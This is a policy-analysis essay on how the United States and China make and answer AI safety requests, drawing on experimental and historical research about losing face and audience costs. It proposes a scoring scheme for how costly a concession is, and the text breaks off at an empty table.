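# AI safety requests that a strategic rival could accept without losing face

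## What the United States and China ask of each other on AI safety

Governments and companies that worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) ask their rivals to take precautions too, such as reporting accidents, showing how they test their systems, guarding those systems against theft, and building them more slowly. A safety request is a measure to reduce AI risk that one rival asks the other to take, alone or jointly. Accepting one can cost money or weaken a country's security. The accepting government can also lose face, meaning that it loses standing at home or abroad because people see it as having yielded. The United States and China are the main case because their companies build nearly all of the most capable models and their governments treat each other as competitors.

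In September 2026 the Chinese government rejected one safety request and accepted another. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in AI development. Asked about the essay two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). On 25 September, as President Xi Jinping ended a state visit to Washington, China and the United States announced an incident channel for warning each other of a serious AI event.

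The two requests differ in size, author, form and substance, so the contrast between the two answers is suggestive but cannot show which difference mattered. Amodei wanted a whole industry to slow down, whereas the channel is only a means of communication. He runs a competitor of Chinese firms and made his case in public, while officials worked out the channel before a summit and both presidents endorsed it. Amodei's essay also urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, so as to preserve the American lead. Guo's reply did not separate this demand from the slowdown, but an editorial in the state-run Global Times did, attacking the essay's "containment provisions". The coolness was not only Chinese, since President Donald Trump had played down the calls for a slowdown a day before Guo spoke.

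### The terms and the requests

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers train one with a program that works through vast amounts of data and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can run it without the developer's help. Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres.

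Almost all Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download their weights. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say Chinese firms do this to embed their technology at home and abroad. It also creates a safety risk, because users can alter a downloaded model without its maker knowing, and their changes may remove the maker's safeguards.

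An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, above all whether it can help with something dangerous. Some of this testing is secret. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) reports that American nuclear security officials and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024 to see whether they could help someone with nuclear or radiological weapons. A presidential order of June 2026 added a classified test of hacking ability and encourages developers to hand over their strongest models up to 30 days before release, though taking part is voluntary.

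Export controls are government limits on selling technology abroad, here mainly AI chips and the machines that make them. In June 2026 the US government applied them to AI models too. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos, which found previously unknown software flaws, and then released Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that three days after the release, officials ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to both models, and the company took Fable 5 off the market. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the newer Mythos 5 to approved American users.

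With these terms the main safety requests are easy to state:

- Human control of weapons: a government promises that people, and not an AI system, will take certain military decisions, above all the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Incident reporting: each side tells the other when an AI system has caused, or may be about to cause, serious harm across borders.
- Evaluation disclosure: a government or company tells others how it tested a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or what the tests found.
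- Weight security: developers protect the weights of their strongest models against spies, criminals and other thieves.
- Compute caps: both sides accept a limit on the computing power used to train or run AI.

Officials have already touched on most of these requests. The two governments have made a joint statement on nuclear weapons and agreed to the incident channel, and the Americans expect to compare testing methods. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also talked about keeping powerful models away from non-state groups, a goal close to securing model weights. None of the summit outcomes includes a compute cap.

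### Official talks from 2024 to 2026

The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology official, and Seth Center, a State Department envoy, led the American team. China sent officials from its Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Accounts of what went wrong differ. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent foreign-policy officials, so the discussion turned to politics and trade. Asia Society faults both sides for sending generalists who had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier models. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of president in Washington.

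Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In June 2026 Asia Society still counted this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

Talks revived under Trump, who met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent spoke afterwards of a "protocol" on best practices, and on 19 May Guo confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. Beijing presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States had not issued a matching statement by June. Asia Society interprets this difference as a sign that the two countries' institutions are not equally ready. American reluctance to advertise cooperation with China could also explain the silence.

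The first exchange on AI under Trump took place in New York in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. A Chinese Commerce Ministry statement of 24 September, carried in Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it. The Washington summit followed within days. Its official Chinese summary, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists AI as item seven, which includes a standing AI Dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and the incident channel.

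Each government described the result in its own terms. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would come "by November". The Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" with an exchange "in November". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the phrase is missing from the Chinese text. Neither government seems to have made the other correct its version. The different wording changed nothing of substance, and it let each government present the result to its own public in familiar terms.

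Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the state news agency's account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy.

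It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place, as no public record of it appears to have surfaced by early December. When a reporter asked on 8 October for the date and the participants, the Foreign Ministry passed the question to "the competent department", as Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* reported. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue. The Chinese account of that meeting does not mention a session. Five days later the commentator Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the exchange as scheduled for November.

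This silence is weak evidence that nothing happened. The Commerce Ministry disclosed the New York exchange only afterward, and officials may have met again without saying so. Either government could also count the leaders' hour together in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. But if a dialogue leaves no public record, outsiders cannot judge what either side has accepted.

### Who speaks for each government

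On the American side the lead belongs to Bessent, whose department has little history in AI. Trump had put Bessent in charge of the trade negotiations from which the dialogue grew, and Asia Society expected the small Treasury staff to struggle with the many other agencies that want a seat. On the Chinese side there had been a rumour that Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff and a member of the party's top committee, would attend. In New York the lead was He, who runs trade talks with the United States. The division of labour behind these two men looks roughly like this, following Asia Society's map and the September talks:

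| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department; Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks | No single empowered tester; several institutes in a network, the China AI Safety and Development Association |
| Rules for releasing models | No agency with clear authority; testing agreements are voluntary | Cyberspace Administration, which registers AI services and requires security assessments |
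| Security and intelligence | National Security Agency, cyber agencies | Ministries of State Security and Public Security, the military |
| Industry and trade controls | Commerce Department | Industry and Commerce ministries, the state planning commission |
| Talks with the other side | Treasury in the lead; State Department | He Lifeng in the lead; Commerce and Foreign ministries |
| Final decision | The president | Xi and the party leadership |

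Asia Society's main finding is a gap between expertise and authority. CAISI knows more about testing frontier models than any other American agency, but it cannot stop a release. In April 2026, the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because of an earlier job at Anthropic. The Chinese Foreign Ministry, whose spokespeople give most of the public answers on AI, has neither the rank nor the technical staff to direct the bodies that manage the industry.

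This makes a refusal harder to interpret, because a government that fails to answer a safety request may fear looking weak or may have nobody able to agree to it. The ministry's reply of 8 October could be an evasion, but it is also the reply one would expect from officials who do not run the dialogue.

### What each side wants besides safety

Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, safety requests are discussed alongside soybeans and tariffs. MacCarthy and Schonander had advised against this in July. They wanted technical experts to hold regular exchanges without trading concessions, and to keep chip controls, open-weight models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. The governments have kept the AI items modest, as MacCarthy and Schonander hoped, but have not separated them from the trade bargaining.

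The United States has asked China for many things. In early November, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer pressed China to keep its promises on farm purchases, rare earths and other critical minerals (Sedensky, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*, 2026). At the Washington summit, the White House said, China also committed to import at least 10 million tonnes of coal. The Americans welcomed new Chinese controls on two chemicals used to make fentanyl (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Trump also wanted China to use its influence with Iran.

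China's government wants relief from American trade restrictions, and Xi came to Washington seeking a halt to US arms sales to Taiwan, according to WPLG's *Trump hails ‘truly great friendship’ with China’s Xi Jinping as summit begins* (2026). Advanced chips remained in dispute at Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who thought progress would be much easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls. The wider bargain depends on a truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

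China also has a request about where AI rules are made. Asked on 28 September whether talks with the United States were enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo welcomed the talks but said that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xi has also promoted a new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. If the United States accepted either body as the source of AI rules, it would be joining a process it does not lead.

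### A rival in both directions

American writing on AI safety requests tends to doubt that China would accept them, but Beijing has the same doubt about the United States. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) recalls that Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", and was reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. That month, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through "distillation", or training one model on the outputs of another. The Chinese Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

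Each government therefore faces requests it could hardly grant. The analyst Paul Triolo calls Chinese access to the strongest American models, even for defending computer networks, "politically radioactive" in Washington. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure on Chinese firms to stop publishing model weights as an attempt to hold back their business in the name of safety. The United States places no such restriction on its own companies. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has proposed an agreement that would put "some constraints" on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities, and a Chinese negotiator would notice that only the American constraints are described as modest.

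Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society told ABC News that each country wants to keep the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. She asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the Americans wanted help with it while restricting China's access to compute. The two sides are suspicious of each other even on technical questions. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it, but people in Washington can easily take this for a bid to obtain American technology. When American laboratories give their own government's testers access to their models, Chinese observers may see companies joining the national-security state.

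## What losing face means and how it has been measured

When rival governments distrust each other over technology, each has practical reasons to refuse a safety request, because accepting could expose secrets or help a competitor. A government may also refuse because accepting would make it look weak, even if the request would otherwise do it almost no harm. These two motives are hard to tell apart in real negotiations, so much of the evidence about face comes from experiments, in which a researcher can change how a concession looks while keeping everything else the same.

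### Face, resolve, status and material loss

The usual definition of face comes from Goffman, a sociologist who studied everyday encounters. *Interaction Ritual* (1967) describes face as the good standing that people claim for themselves in public by the way they act. The claim lasts only as long as other people accept it. An expert can therefore lose face by making a beginner's mistake in front of colleagues, but not by making it alone.

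Governments make such claims too. The United States and China both present themselves as great powers that take orders from nobody, and a visible concession contradicts that image. But Kang (1991) reviewed earlier research in *Face Strategies in Negotiation* and concluded that bargainers want to look flexible as well as firm, since two parties who never concede anything get no deal. A government that rejected every safety request could lose standing by looking reckless.

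Three other losses often accompany a face cost. A material loss is a loss of money, secrets or military strength. A reputation for resolve is what others expect a government to do the next time someone threatens it. International status is a country's rank among others, for example as the leading AI power. Suppose that one government wants its rival to report serious AI accidents. The rival could suffer each loss without the others:

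- Material loss: the rival had itself proposed an equal exchange of reports, and its reports give away technical secrets. Nobody thinks that it yielded.
- Resolve: the rival refuses in a private meeting, then gives in to a threat, and both sides keep quiet. The officials who made the threat will expect it to work again, but the public knows nothing.
- Status: the rival never answers the request, and meanwhile foreign companies overtake its own. It has dropped a rank without yielding to anyone.
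- Face: the rival was already sending such reports, and the other government tells the press that it forced the rival to do so. No further secrets leak and no official learns anything new, but the public sees a government that obeyed.

The name "super intelligence", which was handled without dispute in September 2026, comes close to the last case. If Washington had insisted on its term in the Chinese text, Beijing could have agreed without losing any chips or secrets, but it would have looked as if Trump had chosen Beijing's words.

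### What people give up to avoid looking weak

In 1968 the psychologist Bert Brown tested whether people would give up winnings to repair a loss of face. Participants bargained with an opponent who secretly worked for Brown and systematically exploited them. An audience then told some participants that they had looked foolish and weak, and told others that they had looked good. According to Johnson (1971), in *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face*, the humiliated players were more likely to retaliate and did so more harshly, although they had to give up winnings to do it. Both groups had been exploited in similar ways, so the exploitation alone cannot explain the difference. Johnson's summary does not say how much they gave up.

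Brown later had people choose between earning more money and avoiding embarrassment. They could earn a large payment by demonstrating an embarrassing task before a panel and describing their feelings about it, or a small one by describing their feelings anonymously on paper. *Performance Evaluation as a Determinant of Willingness to Defend a Counterattitudinal Position* (Druckman and Rozelle, 1975) reports that participants gave up more money to avoid the panel when its members were there to judge them.

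Johnson's own experiment resembles a safety request more closely, because one player tells the other to give something up. Twenty male students in Buffalo each played a nation racing a rival nation to goals worth 3,000, 1,000 or 300 points, which the experimenter would convert into money. The rival, an accomplice, sent a note warning the student to stay away from the 3,000-point goal or be fined 3,000 points. A man called out the moves and plotted them on a wall map for half the students, and an attractive woman did so for the other half, because earlier research suggested that male students cared more about how they looked in front of women.

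Nine of the ten students whom the man observed obeyed the threat at once. Of the ten whom the woman observed, two obeyed at once, four gave in later, and four never did. The fine would have wiped out the prize those four were chasing, while the goal worth 1,000 points was still open to them. This comparison rests on only twenty students, and the woman's presence may have made the students she observed competitive for reasons other than face. Brown's design is more convincing on this point because his audience humiliated people directly.

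An audience can make people more willing to change position. Druckman and Rozelle asked 196 students in Houston to argue against their own religious views in a debate, and told them that refusing the assigned position could weaken their chances of winning. Students who expected observers to rate their performance moved further from their own views. They scored 0.63 on a measure where 1 meant adopting the assigned position completely, against 0.49 for students who expected to debate in private. They apparently wanted to look like good debaters, and changing position helped. An audience therefore discourages whatever it will look down on, and a government whose public admires responsible behaviour might gain by accepting a safety request.

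Kang describes an experiment in which Hiltrop and Rubin asked people to read about a negotiation and rate how strong or weak each offer made a bargainer look. Larger concessions made the bargainer look weaker, but only up to a point, after which conceding more did no further damage. If national audiences react similarly, halving a request would not halve the loss of face, because the first concessions do most of the harm.

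Concern for face can block a deal that both sides want. *Face Threat Sensitivity in Negotiations* describes a study in which buyers and sellers were less likely to reach a mutually beneficial agreement when the seller was especially sensitive to threats to face. Two governments that would both be safer with an incident channel could fail to set one up for the same reason.

### How a public position raises the price of retreat

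National leaders bargain in front of much larger audiences than Brown's, and they have often taken a public position before they consider conceding. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, worked out the consequences in a mathematical model. It begins with a problem of trust. In a crisis each leader knows how willing he or she is to fight, but the opponent does not, and both have reason to exaggerate. Private assurances therefore prove little. The argument then runs as follows:

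1. The leaders confront each other in public, and at every moment each can attack, back down or escalate.
2. A leader who backs down pays an audience cost, meaning a penalty from domestic or foreign observers who see the retreat. The penalty grows as the confrontation goes on.
3. A leader who is bluffing does better to quit early, while quitting is cheap. By continuing to escalate, a leader gives the opponent evidence of being serious.
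4. If neither quits, retreat eventually becomes more expensive than war, and both leaders prefer to fight.

For instance, suppose a leader would lose 10 points by going to war and 2 points by backing down on the first day, with the loss from backing down growing by 1 point each week. After eight weeks the two losses are equal, and after that the leader prefers war. Fearon expected democratic leaders to face higher audience costs, since voters can remove them, and so to be more believable when they escalate.

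Audience costs are narrower than face costs because they arise only when a government retreats from an earlier position. A government that has never mentioned incident reporting can still look weak if it starts reporting on a rival's orders. Fearon's argument still bears on safety requests, because a government that publicly vows never to disclose its test results and then changes its mind incurs an audience cost for breaking its word as well as a face cost for yielding to the rival. A request that provokes such a vow therefore becomes harder to accept.

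Fearon assumed that audiences punish retreat. The political scientist Michael Tomz measured this punishment in 2007 with survey experiments on more than a thousand American adults. Everyone read that one country had invaded another and that the US president had not sent troops to stop it. In one version, the president had said from the start that the United States would stay out. In the other, the president had threatened to push the invaders back. About 33 percent disapproved of the president in the first version and about 49 percent in the second, so the empty threat raised disapproval by roughly 16 percentage points, although the invasion ended the same way. The penalty was larger when the president had shown or used military force before giving up.

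### Nationalist protest and official rhetoric in China

Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, so it is less obvious who would punish them for a retreat. Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist who studies Chinese nationalism, argues that street protesters might. In her account, anti-foreign demonstrations are risky for an authoritarian government because crowds can grow, attract people with other grievances and turn on leaders who seem too soft on the foreign country. Police can disperse a small gathering with little political damage, but stopping a large patriotic march makes the government seem to betray its own cause.

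A government that lets the protest go ahead visibly accepts this risk. Foreign diplomats can infer that a concession would now be harder to make, because the leaders would have to defend it to an angry crowd. Stopping the protest early shows that the government wants to keep room for compromise. Weiss contrasts how China handled two crises with the United States. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, the Chinese authorities let students march on American diplomatic buildings. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, the authorities kept protesters off the streets, and the two governments settled the matter within two weeks.

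The contrast fits Weiss's account but does not establish it, since the embassy bombing killed three people and would probably have caused more anger anyway. The signal also depends on foreigners believing that the crowd could become uncontrollable, and they may dismiss the protest as staged if they think officials are directing it. AI safety requests are unlikely to cause street protests. The Chinese government can show displeasure through spokespeople and state newspapers, but it can soften an editorial much more easily than send a crowd home.

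Surveys give some idea of how much tough language constrains Chinese leaders. In two experiments that Weiss and Allan Dafoe published in 2019, Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened to use force. They also approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government never acted on. This suggests that a Chinese spokesperson can speak harshly about a proposal without ruling out later acceptance, as long as they make no definite commitment. The diplomatic record is consistent with this. In *When and How China De-escalates in Crises*, Tønnesson (2023) argues that over three decades China has tended to back down when it risked a major conflict, even amid harsh rhetoric.

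### Conceding with and without a threat

The most relevant experiment for safety requests asked what a Chinese leader could do to make a concession acceptable at home. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down*, surveyed people in China in 2015 about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. They measured a baseline level of approval for a leader who made concessions, and compared it with approval when the leader conceded in one of five ways:

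| How the leader conceded | Approval compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Pledged to use economic sanctions instead of force | Higher |
| Invoked China's identity as a peaceful country | Higher |
| Pointed to the cost of conflict for China's development | Higher |
| Accepted mediation by the United Nations | Higher |
| Backed down in the face of American military threats | Lower, especially among nationalists and hawks |

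In the four successful versions, the leader could present the retreat as China's choice, made for its own reasons or at the suggestion of a body that both sides recognise, but in the fifth the Americans had made the choice. Quek and Johnston concluded that if public opinion does constrain Chinese leaders, an American strategy of increasing the pressure until China gives way could constrain them further.

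A laboratory experiment found an effect similar to that of United Nations mediation. In *Mediation as an aid to face saving in negotiation*, Pruitt and Johnson (1970) had 96 students bargain, some with a mediator who suggested a settlement halfway between the two positions. Students made substantial concessions after such a suggestion, and the mediator's intervention relieved the feeling of personal weakness that otherwise came with conceding. This effect could be one reason China prefers to discuss AI rules at the United Nations, along with its influence there.

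This suggests that Washington should not attach threats to an AI safety request that Beijing might otherwise accept. The survey evidence may not fully apply, because American pressure over AI consists mostly of export controls, while the 2015 survey tested military threats in a dispute with Japan, whose wartime occupation many Chinese resent. But threats also did harm in games unrelated to war. *The Face of Bargaining* (Deutsch, 1961) reports that pairs of players had the most difficulty agreeing when both could make threats, and somewhat less when only one could. Only pairs in which neither could earned the most that the game allowed. Deutsch discussed these results partly in terms of the players' need to maintain face.

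Threats do not always make it harder for a leader to back down. *Untying Hands* (Quek 2021) examined what a state can do to make it easier for its opponent to concede. Reassurance, framing the issue in terms of norms, and a counterthreat all reduced public disapproval of backing down. A leader who faces real danger may be able to tell the public that retreat is prudent. Quek and Johnston's respondents may have reacted differently because the threat came from a third country with no claim in the dispute, but neither experiment shows whether this is the reason.

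A threat also changes the material consequences of refusing a safety request. If refusing meant losing access to important chips, a government might accept the humiliation. The experiments suggest only that the threat itself causes a loss of face, which it must then outweigh. That makes threats a poor way to secure a measure that is easy to adopt, such as an incident channel.

### Whether audience costs matter in real crises

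Historical studies support Fearon's theory much less than the surveys do. In 2011 the political scientists Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard searched crises since 1945 for leaders constrained by audience costs and found hardly any. They argued that leaders avoid unambiguous threats, that the public cares more about a policy's substance than about a leader's consistency, and that authoritarian opponents do not interpret democratic threats as the theory predicts. The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying a dozen crises between great powers.

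Defenders of the theory reply that historians see a biased sample, because leaders who expect punishment for an empty threat will avoid making one, so the punishment seldom occurs. This reply is fair and compatible with Snyder and Borghard's observation that leaders avoid clear threats. But it also makes the theory hard to refute, since both the presence and the absence of punishment would count in its favour.

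Experiments avoid the biased sample because the researcher decides who reads about an empty threat. But Tomz compared a president who threatened and retreated with one who never threatened, so his 16-point penalty could partly reflect dislike of the threat itself. In 2016, Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger separated reactions to the threat from reactions to the retreat, and found that some Americans punished the president for belligerence and others for inconsistency. The penalty for retreat alone is therefore probably smaller than 16 points.

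Snyder and Borghard also explained their finding by arguing that people care about national honour whether or not their leader has made an explicit threat. If so, the public may resent a humiliating concession even when the leader has broken no promise, which supports the idea of face. Their criticism weakens the claim that leaders can bind themselves by what they say, but visibly giving in to a rival could still harm a government.

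The public's interest in substance is harder to apply to AI, because few people in either country have firm views on evaluation disclosure or weight security. They may ignore agreements on these subjects, in which case leaders would lose almost no face at home. Or they may rely on appearances because they cannot judge the content, and follow whichever politician or newspaper first calls the agreement a surrender.

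### Is face a Chinese concern?

Western writers have long treated face as a Chinese peculiarity. Ho (1980), in *Face and Stereotyped Notions About Chinese Face Behavior*, traces the stereotype to writers such as Arthur Smith, an American missionary who wrote in 1894 that the Chinese had "a strong dramatic instinct" and cared about form rather than facts. Smith drew his first impressions from his servants and applied them to a whole people. Later scholars repeated the claim that face governed Chinese behaviour. Ho objected that this labelled the behaviour without explaining it, much as calling a schoolboy lazy doesn't explain why he skips his homework.

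Analysts could easily make the same mistake about AI. If they attribute every Chinese refusal to face, they will overlook ordinary causes, such as a fear of espionage or an official's lack of authority to agree. A face explanation is useful only if it predicts that the same government would accept the same measure in a less humiliating form.

Ho thought that the Chinese were more conscious of face than other peoples, partly because their language has a rich vocabulary for it, but he doubted that only they cared about it. He discussed the anthropologist Hsien-chin Hu's 1944 distinction between *mien-tzu*, the prestige that comes from success, and *lien*, society's confidence in a person's moral character. Ho noted that everyday speech mixes the two words, but the distinction is useful for AI safety requests. Treating China as a junior partner would question its prestige, and implying that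 its developers are reckless would question its character. American companies could take offence at that implication as easily as Chinese ones.

The evidence from the United States is at least as good. Johnson's defiant students were in Buffalo, and the people who punished Tomz's hypothetical president were American adults. In a March 1965 memorandum, John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, gave a weight to each American aim in Vietnam. He assigned 70 percent to avoiding a humiliating defeat that would damage America's reputation as a guarantor, 20 percent to keeping territory out of Chinese hands, and 10 percent to a better life for the South Vietnamese. McNaughton combined face with reputation for resolve, as officials often do, so the 70 percent covers both.

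American leaders have shown the same concern in direct dealings with China. While China was still holding the American crew after the 2001 collision, two prominent conservatives, Robert Kagan and William Kristol, called the affair a national humiliation. The Bush administration refused to accept blame, although it said it was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death in the letter that secured the crew's release. When a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing. Republicans accused President Biden of weakness for waiting until the balloon was over the ocean to have it shot down. Washington had other grounds for anger, since the balloon had violated American airspace, but the quarrel at home was largely about whether the president looked weak.

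Ordinary citizens in China and the United States are also alike in mistaking the other country's defensive steps for aggression, as the theory of the security dilemma predicts. This finding comes from parallel survey experiments in the two countries, summarised on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page. The experiments also showed that imagining the situation from the rival's point of view, which scholars have often recommended, helps less than they had thought and can backfire when people feel that the rival threatens their identity or goals.

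## What makes the same request cheap or costly to accept

In Quek and Johnston's survey, a Chinese leader who made a concession gained or lost approval depending on who seemed to have chosen it. Safety requests probably work in a similar way, so a government might refuse a measure in one form and accept it in another. Six questions help estimate how much face a government would lose by accepting a particular form. A simple rule then compares that loss with the government's other gains and losses.

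### The six tests

Each test gives a score of 0, 1 or 2, and a higher score means a higher face cost for the side that accepts.

| Test | Question | Scores 0 | Scores 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Does the request fix the rival's rank? | It treats the two sides as equals | It writes a lower position into the terms |
| Authorship | Who wrote it? | The accepting side, or both together | The rival alone |
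| Symmetry | Do both sides do it? | Both, at the same time | Only the accepting side |
| Publicity | How public is it? | A few officials know | The rival announces it to the world |
| Reversibility | Can it be undone? | It lapses unless both renew it | It is permanent |
| Exposure | How much must outsiders see? | Nothing | Foreign inspectors enter the premises |

The scores are judgements, and analysts in Beijing and Washington may well score the same request differently. The scale is ordinal, so a 2 is worse than a 1 but not necessarily twice as bad. The scores are most useful for comparing two versions of one request.

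Rank was a large part of the problem with the September 2026 calls for a slowdown, because if everyone slows down together, whoever is behind stays behind. Trump called the fears behind these calls a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state media saw them as a scheme to help the United States, ChinaTechNews reported. The wording of a request can also grant rank. When Guo announced the planned dialogue in May, he called China and the United States "two leading AI powers", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A request worded that way would score 0 in Beijing, though Americans who think their country leads alone might give it a 1.

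Authorship matters because people judge a leader partly by who seems to be shaping the deal. *The Power of Compromise* (2020) challenges the belief that leaders who compromise always lose respect at home, and examines the effect of proposal power, the chance to make the offer that the other side must answer. Washington could therefore present a request as support for something China has already proposed. For example, East View Press' *AI for Good* lists a Chinese governance initiative from 2023 and a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building that the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in 2024.

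The side that asks can lose face too. According to Asia Times (2026), when news came out in July 2026 that the Americans wanted talks on AI, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington was afraid of losing its lead.

Symmetry lets a government describe a concession as an exchange. At the September summit, the two governments agreed to reciprocal tariff cuts worth $30 billion, so neither had to explain why it alone had given way. Both like to describe their relations in these terms. Guo spoke of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", Xinhua reported, and the White House titled its summary of the summit *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). But equal duties can burden one side more, so a request that looks symmetrical may deserve a 1.

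The trade war shows how publicity can make concessions awkward for a rival. On 1 December 2018, Trump and Xi met over dinner in Buenos Aires and agreed to a 90-day pause. The White House immediately published a list of Chinese concessions, including large purchases of American goods and talks on the forced transfer of technology. Beijing took four days to confirm the pause and the subjects of the talks, in much more guarded language. *China’s dilemma in trade war talks with US* reports that when the American embassy posted a Chinese translation of the White House statement on WeChat, the country's most popular social network, censors kept it from spreading. Chinese officials insisted that the purchases were not concessions and would meet the "growing demands of the Chinese people".

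The government that makes a request partly controls how much face a rival loses by accepting it. In 1999, Premier Zhu Rongji was negotiating China's entry into the World Trade Organization when the US trade office published his concessions on its website. Hawks in China called Zhu a traitor, and the political scientist David Zweig said that the premier almost lost his job. Chinese leaders had been willing to concede in private, but the American announcement made them lose more face.

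Trade negotiators often keep concessions reversible. In August 2025 the United States suspended its heightened tariffs on Chinese goods until 10 November rather than abolishing them, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Continues the Suspension of the Heightened Tariffs* (2025). After Trump and Xi met that autumn, the United States put off a new export rule on affiliates of blacklisted Chinese firms until 10 November 2026, as Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reported. American officials could tell critics at home that the restrictions would return if China broke its word. But China cannot plan around a suspension that may end within months.

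The Cuban missile crisis is a good example of exposure. In 1962 the United States wanted proof that Soviet nuclear missiles had left Cuba, but Fidel Castro refused to admit inspectors. Soviet crews instead uncovered the missiles on the decks of their ships so that American aircraft could photograph them. Inspections can also reveal secrets, but that is a material harm, and the exposure score covers only the indignity of having a rival check.

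The tests overlap. For example, an insulting demand does little damage if nobody hears about it, so publicity affects how much the other scores matter. A total out of 12 is therefore only a rough guide.

### When a government accepts

The face cost is only one part of the decision. A government should accept a safety request if

G − M − F ≥ W, where F = q × h.

G is the safety gain for the government that accepts, M is the material cost, F is the loss of face and W is the value of refusing. F depends on q, the share of the audience that sees the acceptance as yielding, and h, the harm to the government if the whole audience sees it that way. All of these except q are in the same arbitrary units.

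Suppose that a request has a safety gain of 3 and a material cost of 1, that h, the loss of face if the whole audience sees acceptance as yielding, is 5, and that refusing is worth 0. If 60 percent of the audience sees acceptance as yielding, the loss of face is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so accepting is worth 3 − 1 − 3 = −1 and the government refuses. If only 20 percent sees it that way, the loss of face is 1, so accepting is worth +1 and the government accepts. With the same safety gain and material cost, the break-even point is 40 percent.

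No formula converts the six scores into q and h. Publicity, authorship and symmetry mostly affect how many people see acceptance as yielding (q), while rank, reversibility and exposure mostly affect how much that perception hurts the rival (h). A few senior party members or senators in the audience can also matter more than millions of newspaper readers.

Refusing can have value in itself, because a leader may win applause for standing up to a rival. If W were 1 in this example, the government would accept only if at most 20 percent saw acceptance as yielding. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models how domestic politics affects international negotiations. When voters choose leaders based on what they expect them to do in future, hawks may reject deals that would benefit both countries. In extreme cases, hawks agree to worse deals than doves would.

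Under this rule, a threat can also backfire. Suppose Washington threatens a penalty worth 1 point, so W falls to −1. If the threat becomes public and the share of the audience that sees acceptance as yielding rises from 20 to 80 percent, the loss of face rises from 1 to 4. Accepting is then worth 3 − 1 − 4 = −2, which is worse than the −1 from refusing, so the government refuses a measure it would have accepted without the threat.

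The rule treats a government as a single careful decision-maker, and neither Washington nor Beijing is one. Its main use is to separate two ways of making a request acceptable: changing the measure itself, which alters G or M, and changing only how the measure looks.

### Ways to lower the face cost

One way is to let each government use its own words, as with the two names for the new dialogue. The official texts compare as follows:

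| | White House, 25 September 2026 | Chinese State Council, 26 September 2026 |
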